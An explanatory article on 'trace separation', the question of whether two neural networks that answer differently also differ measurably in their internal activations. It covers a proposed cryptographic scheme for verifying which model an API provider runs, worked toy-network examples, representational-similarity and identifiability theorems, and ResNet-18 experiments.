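# Do different neural networks leave separable activation traces?

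## What is an activation trace, and when are two of them separable?

To turn an input into an output, a neural network computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. An activation trace is the full list of these numbers for one input, from the first layer to the last. Two networks have trace separation if, whenever they give sufficiently different answers to the same input, their traces also differ by at least some minimum amount. In that case, the trace can be used to tell which network produced an answer.

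The formal definition comes from cryptography rather than machine learning. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, posted in March 2026, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues propose a way for customers to check a remote AI service with little computation. Their method assumes that traces are separable, which they support with experiments but do not prove.

### Activations, layers and traces

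A network consists of units, also called neurons, and connections between them. Each connection carries a number, its weight, and training sets the weights. Each unit holds one number, its activation, which depends on the activations of the units that feed into it (its parents). To compute it, multiply each parent's activation by the weight on the connection, add up the products, and pass the sum through a fixed non-linear function φ. For unit j, with i running over its parents:

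aⱼ = φ( Σᵢ wᵢⱼ aᵢ )

A common choice of φ is ReLU, the rectified linear unit, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Many networks also add a constant to each sum, but one can treat that constant as the weight on an extra parent whose activation is always 1.

Units sit in layers. The input fills the first layer, the units in each later layer have their parents in the layer before, and the activations of the last layer are the output. An image classifier may output one score per category. A language model outputs one score for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Traces of language models are long. For one run of Llama-2-7B, a Meta model with seven billion weights, Anchuri and colleagues worked with 192 tables of 64 by 4,096 numbers, or about 50 million values.

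A network small enough to work by hand has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, two hidden units between input and output, and two outputs. Call it M:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂), outputs h₁ + h₂ and h₁ − h₂

A second network, M′, differs from M in one weight, so its first hidden unit computes ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂). The two networks behave as follows on the input (2, 1).

| Unit | M | M′ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
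| h₁ | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| h₂ | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| First output | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| Second output | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Excluding the shared input, M has the trace (3, 3, 6, 0) and M′ has (4, 3, 7, 1). Changing one weight changed three of the four numbers.

In practice, near-copies like M′ come mainly from fine-tuning and quantisation. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, which shifts many weights a little. Quantisation stores the weights at lower precision, say 8 bits each instead of 16, to save memory and computing time. If the only values available were multiples of 0.25, a weight of 0.73 would become 0.75. Both methods usually keep the original model's connections and change their weights slightly.

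### Why the question arose

Most people who use a large language model don't run it themselves. They send text to a provider's API (programming interface) and get text back, and they cannot see which network wrote the reply. Even when a developer has published a model's weights, running it often takes more hardware than users have. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) gives the example of Kimi K2, an open-weight model whose official guide lists 16 specialised chips as the smallest deployment. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "model substitution" for when a provider advertises one model and runs another, which may be a smaller sibling, a quantised copy, a fine-tuned variant or an unrelated model. A provider may do this to save money by running a smaller model, or it may simply be overloaded and reroute some requests. Providers sometimes disclose the substitution.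 When Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5, it said that another model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer queries on some sensitive topics, in under 5% of sessions on average.

The undisclosed kind is much more common in some places than in others. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 endpoints from unofficial resellers of well-known models, and 11 failed an identity check. (An endpoint is one model as served by one provider.) *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) found far fewer mismatches on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many providers. It identified models from their one-word answers to prompts such as "Name a sound", and 92 of 96 endpoints matched the model they claimed to serve. One of the other four was selling Google's Gemma 4 under the name of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick.

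Forty one-word answers can expose a swap, but internal numbers are still worth checking, partly because answers reveal gross substitutions far more readily than fine ones. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish several models' text from that of their 8-bit copies, and accuracy stayed at about 50%, no better than chance. Statistical tests on many samples do better. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, found that 11 of 31 commercial Llama endpoints gave a different distribution of answers from the weights Meta had released. But such a test assesses an endpoint over many queries and can't show which model produced a particular answer. A provider can send only a fraction of its traffic to the substitute, or recognise well-known test questions and use the real model for those.

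The customer wants assurance that each output really is the result of running the advertised program on the given input. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, use the standard term computational integrity for this. Cryptographers can already prove such statements in full, but the proofs take a lot of computation. When Anchuri and colleagues timed one of the leading systems, a proof for a single run of Llama-2-7B took 388 seconds. They therefore looked for a method that needs less computation, and the trace was the obvious thing to use.

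### Provider, verifier and commitment

The provider runs the model, and the verifier, either the customer or an auditor, checks which model ran. The verifier wants to look at a few numbers per answer rather than download all 50 million, and it needs to know that the provider did not make those few up after learning which ones it would have to show.

A commitment solves this by fixing a long list of values in a short digest that doesn't contain them. Anchuri and colleagues use a Merkle tree, which relies on a hash function, a procedure that turns any data into a short string so that nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same string. To commit to the toy trace (3, 3, 6, 0), the provider hashes each of the four numbers, hashes the first two results together and the last two together, and finally hashes those two results into one, which is the commitment. To open the third entry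 later, the provider sends the value 6, the hash of the fourth entry and the joint hash of the first pair. The verifier uses these to recompute the top hash and checks that it matches the commitment. If the provider sent 5 instead of 6, the hashes would not match. Openings stay short for long lists because doubling the length of the list adds only one hash to each opening.

The scheme uses two commitments. One covers the weights of the advertised model. It is computed and published once, after training, and the method assumes this was done honestly. The other covers the trace, and the provider makes a new one for every query. The verifier chooses positions at random only after receiving the trace commitment, following a path from an output back to the input, and checks the opened activations against the opened weights. The verifier therefore sees some of the model's weights, which a company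 with a secret model may not accept.

A commitment prevents a provider from changing its trace later, but the provider can still commit to the trace of a substitute model. The verifier can detect the substitution only if a few random checks are enough to distinguish that trace from the one the advertised model would have produced.

### The definition

Anchuri and colleagues define the trace separation property for three probability distributions, from which an advertised model, a substitute model and a query are drawn at random. Both models run on the query, and each produces an output and a trace. The distributions have the property if the probability is at most ε that the two outputs are at least δ apart but the two traces are less than τ apart.

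Pr[ Δ(M(q), M′(q)) ≥ δ ⇒ Δ(t, t′) ≥ τ ] ≥ 1 − ε

Here δ is the output threshold, τ the trace threshold and ε the failure probability. Δ is a distance, which can differ between outputs and traces, and the definition prescribes neither. The paper's appendix on estimating the thresholds uses the Euclidean distance between the two lists of output scores as the output distance. For the trace distance, it averages the absolute differences between corresponding units' activations within each layer, then averages over the layers, excluding those in which the two models hardly differ. On the input (2, 1), the toy outputs (6, 0) and (7, 1) are √2, or about 1.41, apart. The average difference is 0.5 in the hidden layer and 1 in the output layer, so the trace distance is 0.75.

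In the toy pair, M and M′ can differ only through h₁, which enters both outputs with weight 1, so a gap of size d in h₁ always produces an output distance of 1.41d and a trace distance of 0.75d. If δ = 1 and τ = 0.5, outputs at least 1 apart require d to be at least 0.71, which puts the traces at least 0.53 apart. This exceeds τ, so the pair has the property for every possible query, and ε is zero.

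On the input (2, 0), both toy models have the trace (2, 4, 6, −2), so no test could tell them apart there, and a customer would get the same output from either. Without the output threshold δ, the claim would be false for this pair and for any two models that sometimes compute exactly the same thing. Anchuri and colleagues add that many applications tolerate small deviations anyway. They expect their method to catch a quantised substitute if its outputs are different enough on typical queries, but good quantisation aims to keep the outputs close to the original model's. The definition may therefore not cover the substitutes that are hardest to detect from outside.

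A trace includes the model's outputs, so two models with different outputs always have unequal traces. A definition of separability that required only unequal traces would therefore hold for any two such models, which is why the definition sets a positive threshold, τ, on the average difference between traces. τ must be large enough to be useful to a verifier that reads only a few entries, and to stand out from the slight differences the same model can produce on different hardware. The estimation procedure discards any candidate τ at or below 0.0001 as possible noise. Because τ is an average, even a large value doesn't show whether the difference is spread over many units or concentrated in a few.

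**The failure probability and the queries.** If δ stays at 1 and τ is raised to 1, the input (2, 1) is a failure, because its outputs are 1.41 apart and its traces are only 0.75 apart. If x₁ is never negative and x₂ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 4, then d equals x₂, the statement fails when x₂ lies between 0.71 and 1.33, and the failure probability ε is 15.7%. If x₂ ranges from 2 to 4 instead, ε is 0, and if x₂ is always 1, ε is 100%. The two networks and both thresholds are the same in all three cases, so a value of ε is meaningful only for a specified distribution of queries.

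Either distribution over models may consist of a single model or a whole family, such as all the models one training recipe could produce from a range of plausible datasets. As an example of single models, Anchuri and colleagues mention a network trained on lawful data and another trained on a forbidden dataset. They acknowledge that the distributions let them confine the claim to models and queries for which they believe it. Some restriction is necessary because someone could build two networks that differ only in the weights of the last layer, and their traces would agree everywhere else.

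The probability in the definition covers all draws, including those in which the outputs are close together and the conditional statement is true by default. A substitute whose outputs differ from the original's by δ or more on only 1% of queries therefore satisfies the definition with ε = 0.01, whatever its traces look like. The estimation procedure is stricter because it calculates the failure rate only over queries on which the outputs differ by δ or more. This raises the rate in the toy example from 15.7% to 19%.

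### Three meanings of "different"

Papers that compare neural networks use the word "different" in several senses, and a result that holds for one sense does not apply to another without further argument.

In the plainest sense, two traces are different if at least one of their entries differs on the same input. For example, (3, 3, 6, 0) and (4, 3, 7, 1) differ in the first, third and fourth positions.

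One can also collect a unit's activations over many inputs and ask whether the two models produce different distributions of values. A common yardstick is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For distributions P and Q, let R be their average. Then

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, R) + ½ KL(Q, R)

where KL(P, R), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the sum of P(v) · log( P(v) / R(v) ) over all values v. With logarithms to base 2, the result runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that share no values. On the three inputs (1, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 1), the unit h₁ takes the values 1, 2, 3 in M and 1, 3, 4 in M′. Two of the three values are common to both, and the divergence is one third. The measure works for anything one can count: Parikh used it to compare an endpoint's one-word answers with those of other providers of the same model.

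Two units can have the same distribution of activations even when their activations differ on every input. For example, if one unit copies x₁ and another copies x₂, then over the inputs (1, 2) and (2, 1) each unit takes the value 1 once and the value 2 once. The divergence between their distributions is zero, but their values differ on both inputs.

The remaining sense is geometric. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey, describes measures that treat a layer's activations on each input as a point in space and compare the shapes of the resulting clouds. Most of these measures ignore the numbering of units, which researchers normally regard as arbitrary. Many also ignore rotations of the whole cloud, because neither renumbering nor rotation changes the distances and angles between points. For example, swapping the two hidden units of M,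 together with their outgoing weights, changes the hidden activations on the input (1, 0) from (1, 2) to (2, 1) but leaves the outputs at 3 and −1. The traces before and after the swap are different in the first sense but the same in the geometric sense.

Trace separation uses the first sense, in which two traces from the same query contain different numbers, and requires the difference to reach a minimum size. The concrete trace distance subtracts one trace from the other unit by unit. This suits the purpose because a customer has one answer to check, and the published commitment to the weights fixes which unit is which, so relabelling the units is no longer harmless.

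It also makes trace separation a demanding property. Two models that differ in distribution or in geometry must have different activations on at least one input, but trace separation requires a sizeable difference on nearly every query where their answers diverge. Anchuri and colleagues started from a remark by Klabunde and colleagues that models with dissimilar outputs must have dissimilar representations at some layer. That remark concerns measures taken over a whole set of inputs, and it excepts cases where the final layer alone accounts for the difference in outputs.

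## Must two models that answer differently also differ inside?

Two models that answer differently must differ in a trivial sense, because the trace includes the output scores, but the difference can be too small to use. Suppose two language models have identical hidden activations, but the second scores one of 32,000 tokens 3 points higher than the first does. This multiplies the token's odds by 20, but the average difference over the output layer is only 0.00009. The procedure for estimating the thresholds would discard a τ that small as possible noise.

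A verifier needs different outputs to imply a sizeable difference in hidden activations. A short calculation shows that this holds in the last hidden layer if both models turn that layer into scores in the same way. The argument supports a much weaker conclusion if they don't, or if the verifier looks at earlier layers.

### Functional and representational similarity

The idea of trace separation grew out of the distinction between functional and representational similarity in a survey by Klabunde and colleagues. Functional similarity concerns outputs. A classifier's scores for N inputs and C categories form a table with N rows and C columns. Representational similarity concerns the activations at a chosen layer, which form a table with N rows and one column per unit.

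Comparing two output tables is straightforward because each column means the same thing in both models, such as the score for "cat". Columns of hidden activations have no such shared meaning, so anyone comparing them must first decide which differences to ignore. The most permissive measures ignore every invertible linear transformation, meaning any reversible remixing of the units into weighted sums, including reordering and rotation.

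Anchuri and colleagues quote the survey's remark that dissimilar outputs require dissimilar representations, but leave out its condition that the final layer alone must not explain the gap in outputs. The argument needs this condition because two models with identical activations in the last hidden layer can still give different outputs if they process those activations differently. If the final step is the same, different outputs mean that the activations already differed, though the difference could be small or large.

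The choice of measure also matters. Klabunde and colleagues expect only that some representational measure will detect a large functional difference, and a given measure may well miss it. They report the criticism that the most permissive measures treat all tables of full rank as equivalent when a layer has more units than there are inputs. A customer with a single query has N = 1, so such a measure cannot distinguish any two non-zero lists of activations. The trace distance avoids this problem by subtracting unit from unit, but for the same reason, general statements about representational similarity don't carry over to it.

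### A bound for the last hidden layer

Let h be the list of numbers in the last hidden layer, after any normalisation, and let W be the output matrix, which has one row of weights per output score. The scores, usually called logits, are u = Wh. A second model with the same W has hidden state h′ and scores u′ = Wh′. Subtracting one from the other gives

u − u′ = W(h − h′)

Write ‖v‖ for the Euclidean length of a list v, and ‖W‖ for the largest factor by which W can stretch any list. Then ‖u − u′‖ is at most ‖W‖ · ‖h − h′‖, and so

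‖h − h′‖ ≥ ‖u − u′‖ / ‖W‖

The toy networks M and M′ share the output weights W, which stretch every list by a factor of √2. On the input (2, 1), their outputs are √2 apart, so their hidden states must be at least 1 apart. The hidden states are (3, 3) and (4, 3), which are exactly 1 apart.

The same bound works if one measures the output gap in probabilities. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) proves that the average squared distance between two models' logits is at least twice the average Kullback–Leibler divergence (in natural logarithms) between their output probabilities. The inequality holds for any distribution of inputs, including one concentrated on a single query. A divergence of 0.5 therefore means the logits are at least 1 apart and the hidden states at least 1/‖W‖ apart.

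However, a different answer does not by itself show a large difference inside. Suppose one model scores "yes" at 5.00 and "no" at 4.99, and the other reverses the scores. If each picks its top word, they give opposite answers, but their logits are only 0.014 apart, so the minimum difference the bound requires between their hidden states is close to zero.

**When the output matrices differ.** If the second model has its own output matrix W′, the difference in logits has two parts:

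u − u′ = W(h − h′) + (W − W′)h′

The second part can account for everything. Take M and change its first output from h₁ + h₂ to h₁ + 2h₂. On the input (2, 1) the outputs move from (6, 0) to (9, 0), while the hidden state stays at (3, 3). The most one can prove in general is

‖h − h′‖ ≥ ( ‖u − u′‖ − ‖W − W′‖ · ‖h′‖ ) / ‖W‖

The right-hand side is positive only if the gap in logits is larger than any gap the change of output matrix could have produced, which is the survey's condition in symbols. In the example, the right-hand side is negative, so the formula gives no information.

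Whether the condition holds depends on the substitute model. A fine-tuned copy keeps the original output matrix only if fine-tuning didn't change that layer. A model trained separately has its own output matrix. A smaller model from the same family usually has fewer hidden units, so h − h′ is undefined.

**Earlier layers.** The bound also weakens as one carries it backwards. Suppose the two models share the weights V of their last hidden layer as well, so that h = ReLU(Vg), where g is the list of activations one layer down. ReLU never increases the distance between two lists, which gives

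‖g − g′‖ ≥ ‖u − u′‖ / ( ‖W‖ · ‖V‖ )

Each further step back divides the bound by another norm and requires the models to share another layer. If every norm is 2, ten steps shrink the bound by a factor of 1,024. The argument also has to stop at some layer, because both models start from the same input. If someone fine-tunes only the top two layers of a model, the original and fine-tuned versions have identical traces in every layer below. The whole difference can therefore sit near the output, and Anchuri and colleagues found that discrepancies typically appeared only in late layers.

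The bound limits the length of h − h′, but not how many units contribute to it. In a layer of 4,096 units where that length is 1, it's possible that only one unit differs. The average difference across the layer is then 0.00024, and a verifier that reads one unit at random has a 1 in 4,096 chance of finding the one that differs. If all the units differ equally, each differs by 1/64, or about 0.016.

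Anchuri and colleagues start from the intuition that two models with substantially different outputs must differ "in many places". This is an additional assumption, and some pairs of models violate it. For example, a network might have one idle unit in its last hidden layer, with incoming weights that are all zero and large outgoing weights. A copy of the network could be identical except for incoming weights that activate this unit when a certain phrase appears. On queries with that phrase, the two models' outputs can be arbitrarily far apart, while their traces differ only in this unit and the output layer. Ordinary training may rarely produce such pairs, but this needs to be tested experimentally.

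### Different activations, same function

The converse is false, because two models can have very different traces and still compute exactly the same function. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) lists the two standard ways of changing a ReLU network's weights without changing its function. One is to reorder the units within a layer, as in the earlier example of swapping the hidden units of M. The other is to multiply a hidden unit's incoming weights and constant by a positive number λ and divide its outgoing weights by λ.

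With λ = 10 on the first hidden unit, M becomes

h₁ = ReLU(10x₁ + 10x₂), h₂ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂), outputs h₁/10 + h₂ and h₁/10 − h₂

On the input (2, 1) the hidden state is now (30, 3) instead of (3, 3), and the outputs are still 6 and 0. The average difference in the hidden layer is 13.5, compared with 0.5 for the network M′, which does give different answers. Since λ can be any positive number, no trace distance is large enough to prove that two models behave differently.

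An honest provider need not worry about this kind of false alarm, because it runs the weights in the published commitment and so obtains the expected trace. But because such false alarms can occur, a measured distance can indicate only that a provider ran different weights, not how wrong the answer is.

Separately trained networks also compute similar functions with quite different weights. In *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, Konda (2026) trained 50 small transformers from different random starting points to sort elliptic curves, a kind of equation from number theory, into two classes. Every pair agreed on more than 98.8% of test predictions. But when Konda blended the weights of two models in varying proportions, accuracy at the worst blend averaged 44%, worse than guessing. Konda did not match up the two models' units before blending, so much of the drop could be due to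 the same units appearing in a different order. The experiment also compared weights, not activation traces.

### Close outputs, distant representations

Reordering and rescaling are harmless relabellings, and one might hope that models with nearly the same outputs have nearly the same hidden states once one corrects for such things. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, showed that this depends on how one measures closeness. They study models whose probability for label y on input x is proportional to

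exp( f(x) · g(y) )

Here f(x) is the last hidden state, a list of M numbers, and g(y) is a list of the same length that corresponds to the label's row in the output matrix W. Many classifiers have this form, as do language models such as GPT-2, whose labels are tokens.

An earlier theorem covers exact agreement. If two such models give the same probabilities for every input and label, and the hidden states and label vectors of one of them span all M dimensions, then an invertible matrix A exists with f(x) = A f′(x) for every x. The outputs therefore determine the last hidden state only up to an invertible linear map, so the individual activations can still be entirely different.

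The 2025 theorem shows that this conclusion need not hold when the models agree only approximately. If M is at least 2 and there are at least M + 1 labels, two models can have an arbitrarily small average Kullback–Leibler divergence even though no linear transformation turns one model's hidden states into the other's.

The proof builds such a pair. In the first model, all label vectors have the same length ρ, and the model predicts the label whose vector is closest in direction to the input's hidden state. The second model swaps the vectors of two labels and rotates the hidden states of those labels' inputs with them, so every hidden state keeps its length and its angle to the vector of its predicted label. This changes which groups of inputs are neighbours. Two groups whose hidden states approach the same point in the first model are 90 degrees apart in the second. No linear transformation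 can separate them like this, because linear transformations keep nearby points nearby.

As ρ increases, the winning label's probability approaches 1 in both models, so the divergence between them approaches zero, but the hidden states don't change. In a simulation, raising ρ from 3 to 18 reduced the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the mean canonical correlation between the hidden states stayed at or below 0.001. Canonical correlation analysis finds a weighted sum of each model's units such that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible, then repeats the search for sums uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The mean of these correlations is 1 if the two representations are linear transformations of each other.

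The divergence misses the change because it weights each label by its probability. When a model is almost certain that a picture shows a cat, the relative scores of "spaceship" and "chair" hardly affect the divergence, but the hidden state still encodes them.

Trained networks show a milder version of the same effect. Nielsen and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. Each classifier's last hidden state had only two numbers. In one model the trucks lay between the automobiles and the ships, and in a retrained copy they lay between the automobiles and the horses. The two models had almost equal test losses, 1.19 and 1.18, but their mean canonical correlation was 0.55. This is evidence that equally good models can differ inside. It is not an example of the theorem's nearly identical outputs, because the divergence between the two models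 was about 1.1, which is far from small.

Close outputs can guarantee similar representations if the measure of closeness gives enough weight to unlikely labels. The 2025 paper defines a log-likelihood variance distance, based on how much the gap between two models' log-probabilities varies across inputs and across labels. If this distance is at most ε, and certain non-degeneracy conditions hold, a measure of dissimilarity between the last-layer representations is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of hidden units. The measure is zero when the representations match after rotation and rescaling. The bound is informative only for ε below 1/(2M), which is about 0.00012 for 4,096 hidden units. Even the CIFAR-10 models, with M = 2, were not close enough for the bound to be informative. On synthetic data, wider networks were closer to each other in both outputs and representations.

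The 2026 follow-up by Nielsen and colleagues uses the distance between logits instead. They prove that if the logits of two models are close, the last hidden states are close to being linear transformations of each other. Closeness in Kullback–Leibler divergence also limits the logit distance, provided that probabilities cannot come too close to zero. A weaker guarantee holds when only one of the two models assigns every label a probability of at least some τ* between 0 and 1/3. When both do, the guarantee is

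(logit distance)² ≤ ( 4 (log τ*)² / τ* ) · divergence

With 32,000 tokens, τ* can be at most 1/32,000, so the factor in front is at least about 14 million. Real language models give many tokens far smaller probabilities, which makes the factor even larger and the guarantee practically useless.

This affects distillation, where a student model learns to reproduce a teacher's outputs. Nielsen and colleagues trained some students to minimise the divergence from the teacher and others to minimise the squared logit distance.

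| Data | Student trained on | Accuracy | Dissimilarity to teacher | Mean canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, 7 labels | Divergence | 99.9% | 49.5 | 0.58 |
| Synthetic, 7 labels | Logits | 99.9% | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100 | Divergence | 48.0% | 87.6 | 0.52 |
| CIFAR-100 | Logits | 49.3% | 0.66 | 0.76 |

Within each dataset, the students were about equally accurate, but those trained on the divergence had very different hidden states from their teachers. A student can match its teacher's answers and still leave a conspicuously different trace. This is mildly good news for a verifier, because a distilled model is a plausible cheap substitute for its teacher. The result is not evidence for trace separation itself, which concerns models whose outputs are far apart.

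In the 2026 paper, Nielsen and colleagues bound the dissimilarity from below by the logit distance, as well as bounding it from above. Different logits therefore imply different representations, as trace separation requires, even when the two output matrices differ. But the dissimilarity measure compares f(x) with Ãf′(x), where Ã is a matrix computed from both models' label vectors. Two models with identical hidden states and different output matrices thus count as dissimilar, although comparing their hidden activations would show no difference.

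Both papers cover only the last hidden layer. According to the 2025 paper, extending the analysis to earlier layers would first require knowing how far a model's outputs determine its intermediate representations, which is an open problem.

### What identifiability theorems recover

Mathematicians also study how much of a network one can reconstruct by observing it. *Algebra Unveils Deep Learning* (Marchetti, Shahverdi and colleagues, 2025) describes identifiability as the problem of recovering a model's parameters (its weights and constants) from the function they define. How much one can recover depends on φ, the function applied between layers. If φ returns its input unchanged, one can multiply a layer by any invertible matrix and undo the change in the next layer, so many different sets of weights define the same function. A non-linear φ removes most of this freedom. For the hyperbolic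 tangent and for polynomials of high degree, mathematicians have proved that for typical weights, only unit-by-unit changes such as reordering and rescaling leave the function the same.

Related results reduce the ambiguity further for some polynomial networks. *Learning on a Razor's Edge* (2025) proves that typical weights share their function with only finitely many other settings. *Polynomial Residual Networks are Generically Identifiable* (2026) proves that, for polynomial networks with skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, a typical network's function determines its weights uniquely.

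In ReLU networks, how fully the function determines the weights depends on the weights themselves. Grillo and Montúfar proved that every architecture with at least two inputs and at least two units in each hidden layer has a whole region of weight settings that the function determines up to reordering and rescaling. This includes the toy architecture, which has 12 parameters when a constant is added at each unit. Each of its two hidden units has one free rescaling, so the function can vary in 10 independent directions. But there are also regions where the weights can change continuously in ways other than rescaling without changing the function, even though no network with fewer units could compute it.

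All these theorems assume that we know the function on every possible input. In *Finite Probes Suffice*, Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues (2026) proved that a finite number of test inputs, or probes, is enough for networks built from analytic functions (very smooth ones such as the hyperbolic tangent). If such a network has q parameters, its outputs on almost any choice of 2q + 1 probes determine the function everywhere. A model with seven billion parameters would need 14 billion probes.

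Far fewer probes are needed when the hidden activations are visible. In a fully connected network, one more probe than the widest layer has units is enough, so 4,097 for a width of 4,096. This holds for almost all weights, provided φ is analytic, invertible and not a polynomial. The weights can be solved for one layer at a time, because the trace contains both the activations entering a layer and those leaving it. Inverting φ turns the outgoing activations back into weighted sums, so each probe gives one linear equation for each unit's weights. With enough probes, these equations have a single solution.

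For stacks of attention layers, which move information between tokens in a transformer, Sarangi and colleagues need d(2H + 1) + 1 suitable probes, where d is the width and H is the number of attention heads. With a width of 4,096 and 32 heads, that is 266,241 probes. The theorem does not cover a transformer's other components, such as normalisation and the fully connected layers.

These results imply that two typical networks with different weights cannot leave identical traces on all the probes. But trace separation also requires a minimum distance between the traces, which a unique solution doesn't guarantee. For example, if a single unit has two incoming weights, no constant and an invertible φ, the probes (1, 1) and (1, 1.001) determine both weights exactly. Raising the first weight by 1 and lowering the second by 1 leaves the weighted sum unchanged on the first probe and changes it by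 only 0.001 on the second, but changes it by 1 on the input (1, 0). A verifier who tolerated differences of 0.001 in the weighted sum would accept the altered unit on both probes.

With ReLU, even exact identification fails. Sarangi and colleagues proved that for any finite set of probes there are two different ReLU networks, each with three hidden units, whose outputs agree on every probe. Full traces don't always help either. For example, suppose one network has hidden units ReLU(x − 0.40), ReLU(x − 0.45) and ReLU(x − 0.50), with output weights 1, −2 and 1, and a second has the same hidden units but double the output weights. The first network's output is zero except for a bump between 0.40 and 0.50 that peaks at 0.05, and the second network's bump is twice as high. On probes at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9 the two networks agree in every hidden activation and in the output, but at 0.45 their outputs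 are 0.05 and 0.10.

Sarangi and colleagues therefore give only an approximate guarantee for ReLU networks. Given enough randomly drawn probes, any network that matches the original on all of them is, with high probability, close to it on average over the input distribution. The number of probes that suffices grows in proportion to L · q · ln q if only the outputs of an L-layer network are visible, and to q · ln q if the hidden activations are visible too. A network that is close on average can still have large errors on a few inputs, and a customer who wants to check one answer has only the trace of that query.

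## How far apart were the traces in the experiments behind the claim?

No theorem guarantees a minimum distance between two models' traces on a given query, so the evidence for trace separation comes from measurements. Anchuri and colleagues compared three pairs of image classifiers and one pair of language models, and reported clear differences in activations for all four. But four pairs are a small sample, and the researchers measured a different quantity from the trace distance in their own procedure for estimating the thresholds.

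### The separation value

For each layer i, Anchuri and colleagues computed what they call the separation value:

sᵢ = | φ(aᵢ₋₁Wᵢ) − φ(a′ᵢ₋₁Wᵢ) |

Here aᵢ₋₁ is the list of activations that layer i receives in the advertised model M, and a′ᵢ₋₁ is the corresponding list in the substitute M′. Wᵢ is the table of weights leading into layer i of M, and φ is the usual non-linear function. The first term is therefore M's activations in layer i, and the second is what M's layer i would produce if it received the substitute's activations from the previous layer. The substitute's weights for layer i don't appear in the formula.

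The toy networks M and M′ from the first section have no φ in their output layer. On the input (2, 1), they give the following values.

| Layer | M's activations | M's weights applied to M′'s preceding activations | Separation value | Actual difference between the traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | (3, 3) | (3, 3) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Output | (6, 0) | (7, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

The networks differ in a weight of the hidden layer, but the separation value at that layer is zero because both networks receive the same input and the formula applies the same weights to it. The difference appears only in the next layer. A positive value in layer i proves that the activations in layer i − 1 differ, since identical activations would give identical results under the same weights.

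The separation value can be zero in every layer even when a substitute's outputs are far from M's. This happens when the substitute differs from M only in its output weights, because the formula doesn't include them. The verifier's local check also subtracts a different pair of numbers, so a separation value is not a rejection rate.

To measure separation along a path, Anchuri and colleagues picked one unit per layer, replaced M's activations along the path with those of M′, and recomputed the formula. They then averaged the results over the path. This average can be well above zero even when some layers, such as the first, contribute nothing.

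### Three pairs of image classifiers

The first experiments used ResNet-18, a popular image classifier with 18 layers and about 11 million weights. Most of its layers are convolutions, in which each unit responds to a small patch of the previous layer. Anchuri and colleagues trained one copy to tell dogs from cats, with 95% accuracy, and another to tell dogs from squirrels, with 98% accuracy. Both copies then processed 3,522 test images of dogs, with 50 random paths per image, 176,100 in all. The lowest average separation on any path was 0.070.

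In a second pair, both models learned to tell dogs from cats. They trained on the same cat pictures, but each had a separate set of 1,500 dog pictures, with no overlap. In a third pair, one model learned to tell Entlebuchers from Scottish Deerhounds, and the other learned to tell Bernese Mountain Dogs from Scottish Deerhounds.

| Pair | Test images | Paths per image | Minimum | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
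| Dog/cat and dog/squirrel | 3,522 | 50 | 0.070 | not given | not given |
| Dog/cat, disjoint dog pictures | 2,509 | not given | 0.081 | 0.302 | 0.293 |
| Dog breeds | 26 | 250 | 0.089 | 0.240 | 0.235 |

The minimum separation was slightly higher for two models that learned the same task than for the pair with different tasks, though one might expect it to be lower. Anchuri and colleagues conclude that trace separation reflects differences in training data as well as differences in task. Random choices in training, such as the order of the examples, could explain the result equally well, since they would produce different weights even in two runs on identical data. The experiments didn't include two models trained on identical data, so they can't show how much of the 0.302 is due to the dog pictures.

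In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the language model Qwen3-1.7B several times, changing only the random seed. They recorded which internal features were active together, kept the 10,000 strongest links between features, and measured the distance between two models by how little their sets of links overlapped. With ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the tuned models were 0.057 to 0.061 from the base model, and two reruns were 0.034 to 0.038 from each other. With DPO, a method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers, the tuned models were 0.032 to 0.036 from the base model after 29 training steps, and the reruns were 0.030 to 0.033 apart. Someone who compared the base model with a single DPO run might attribute the whole difference to DPO, although changing only the seed produces a difference nearly as large.

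A verifier can be less strict about what causes traces to separate. It checks whether the committed weights ran, and retraining with another seed produces different weights, so separation between training reruns is useful too. The cause does matter for using traces to show that a provider trained on forbidden data.

**Differences by layer.** Anchuri and colleagues also calculated the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two models' activations at selected layers. After its first convolution, ResNet-18 groups the rest into four stages. The researchers reported the following values.

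| Layer | Dog/cat and dog/squirrel | Dog/cat, disjoint dog pictures | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 0.0 | 0 | 0.000 |
| End of stage 1 | 0.198 | not given | not given |
| End of stage 3 | 0.285 | 0.269 | 0.287 |
| End of stage 4 | 0.093 | not given | not given |
| Final layer | 0.245 | 0.268 | 0.719 |

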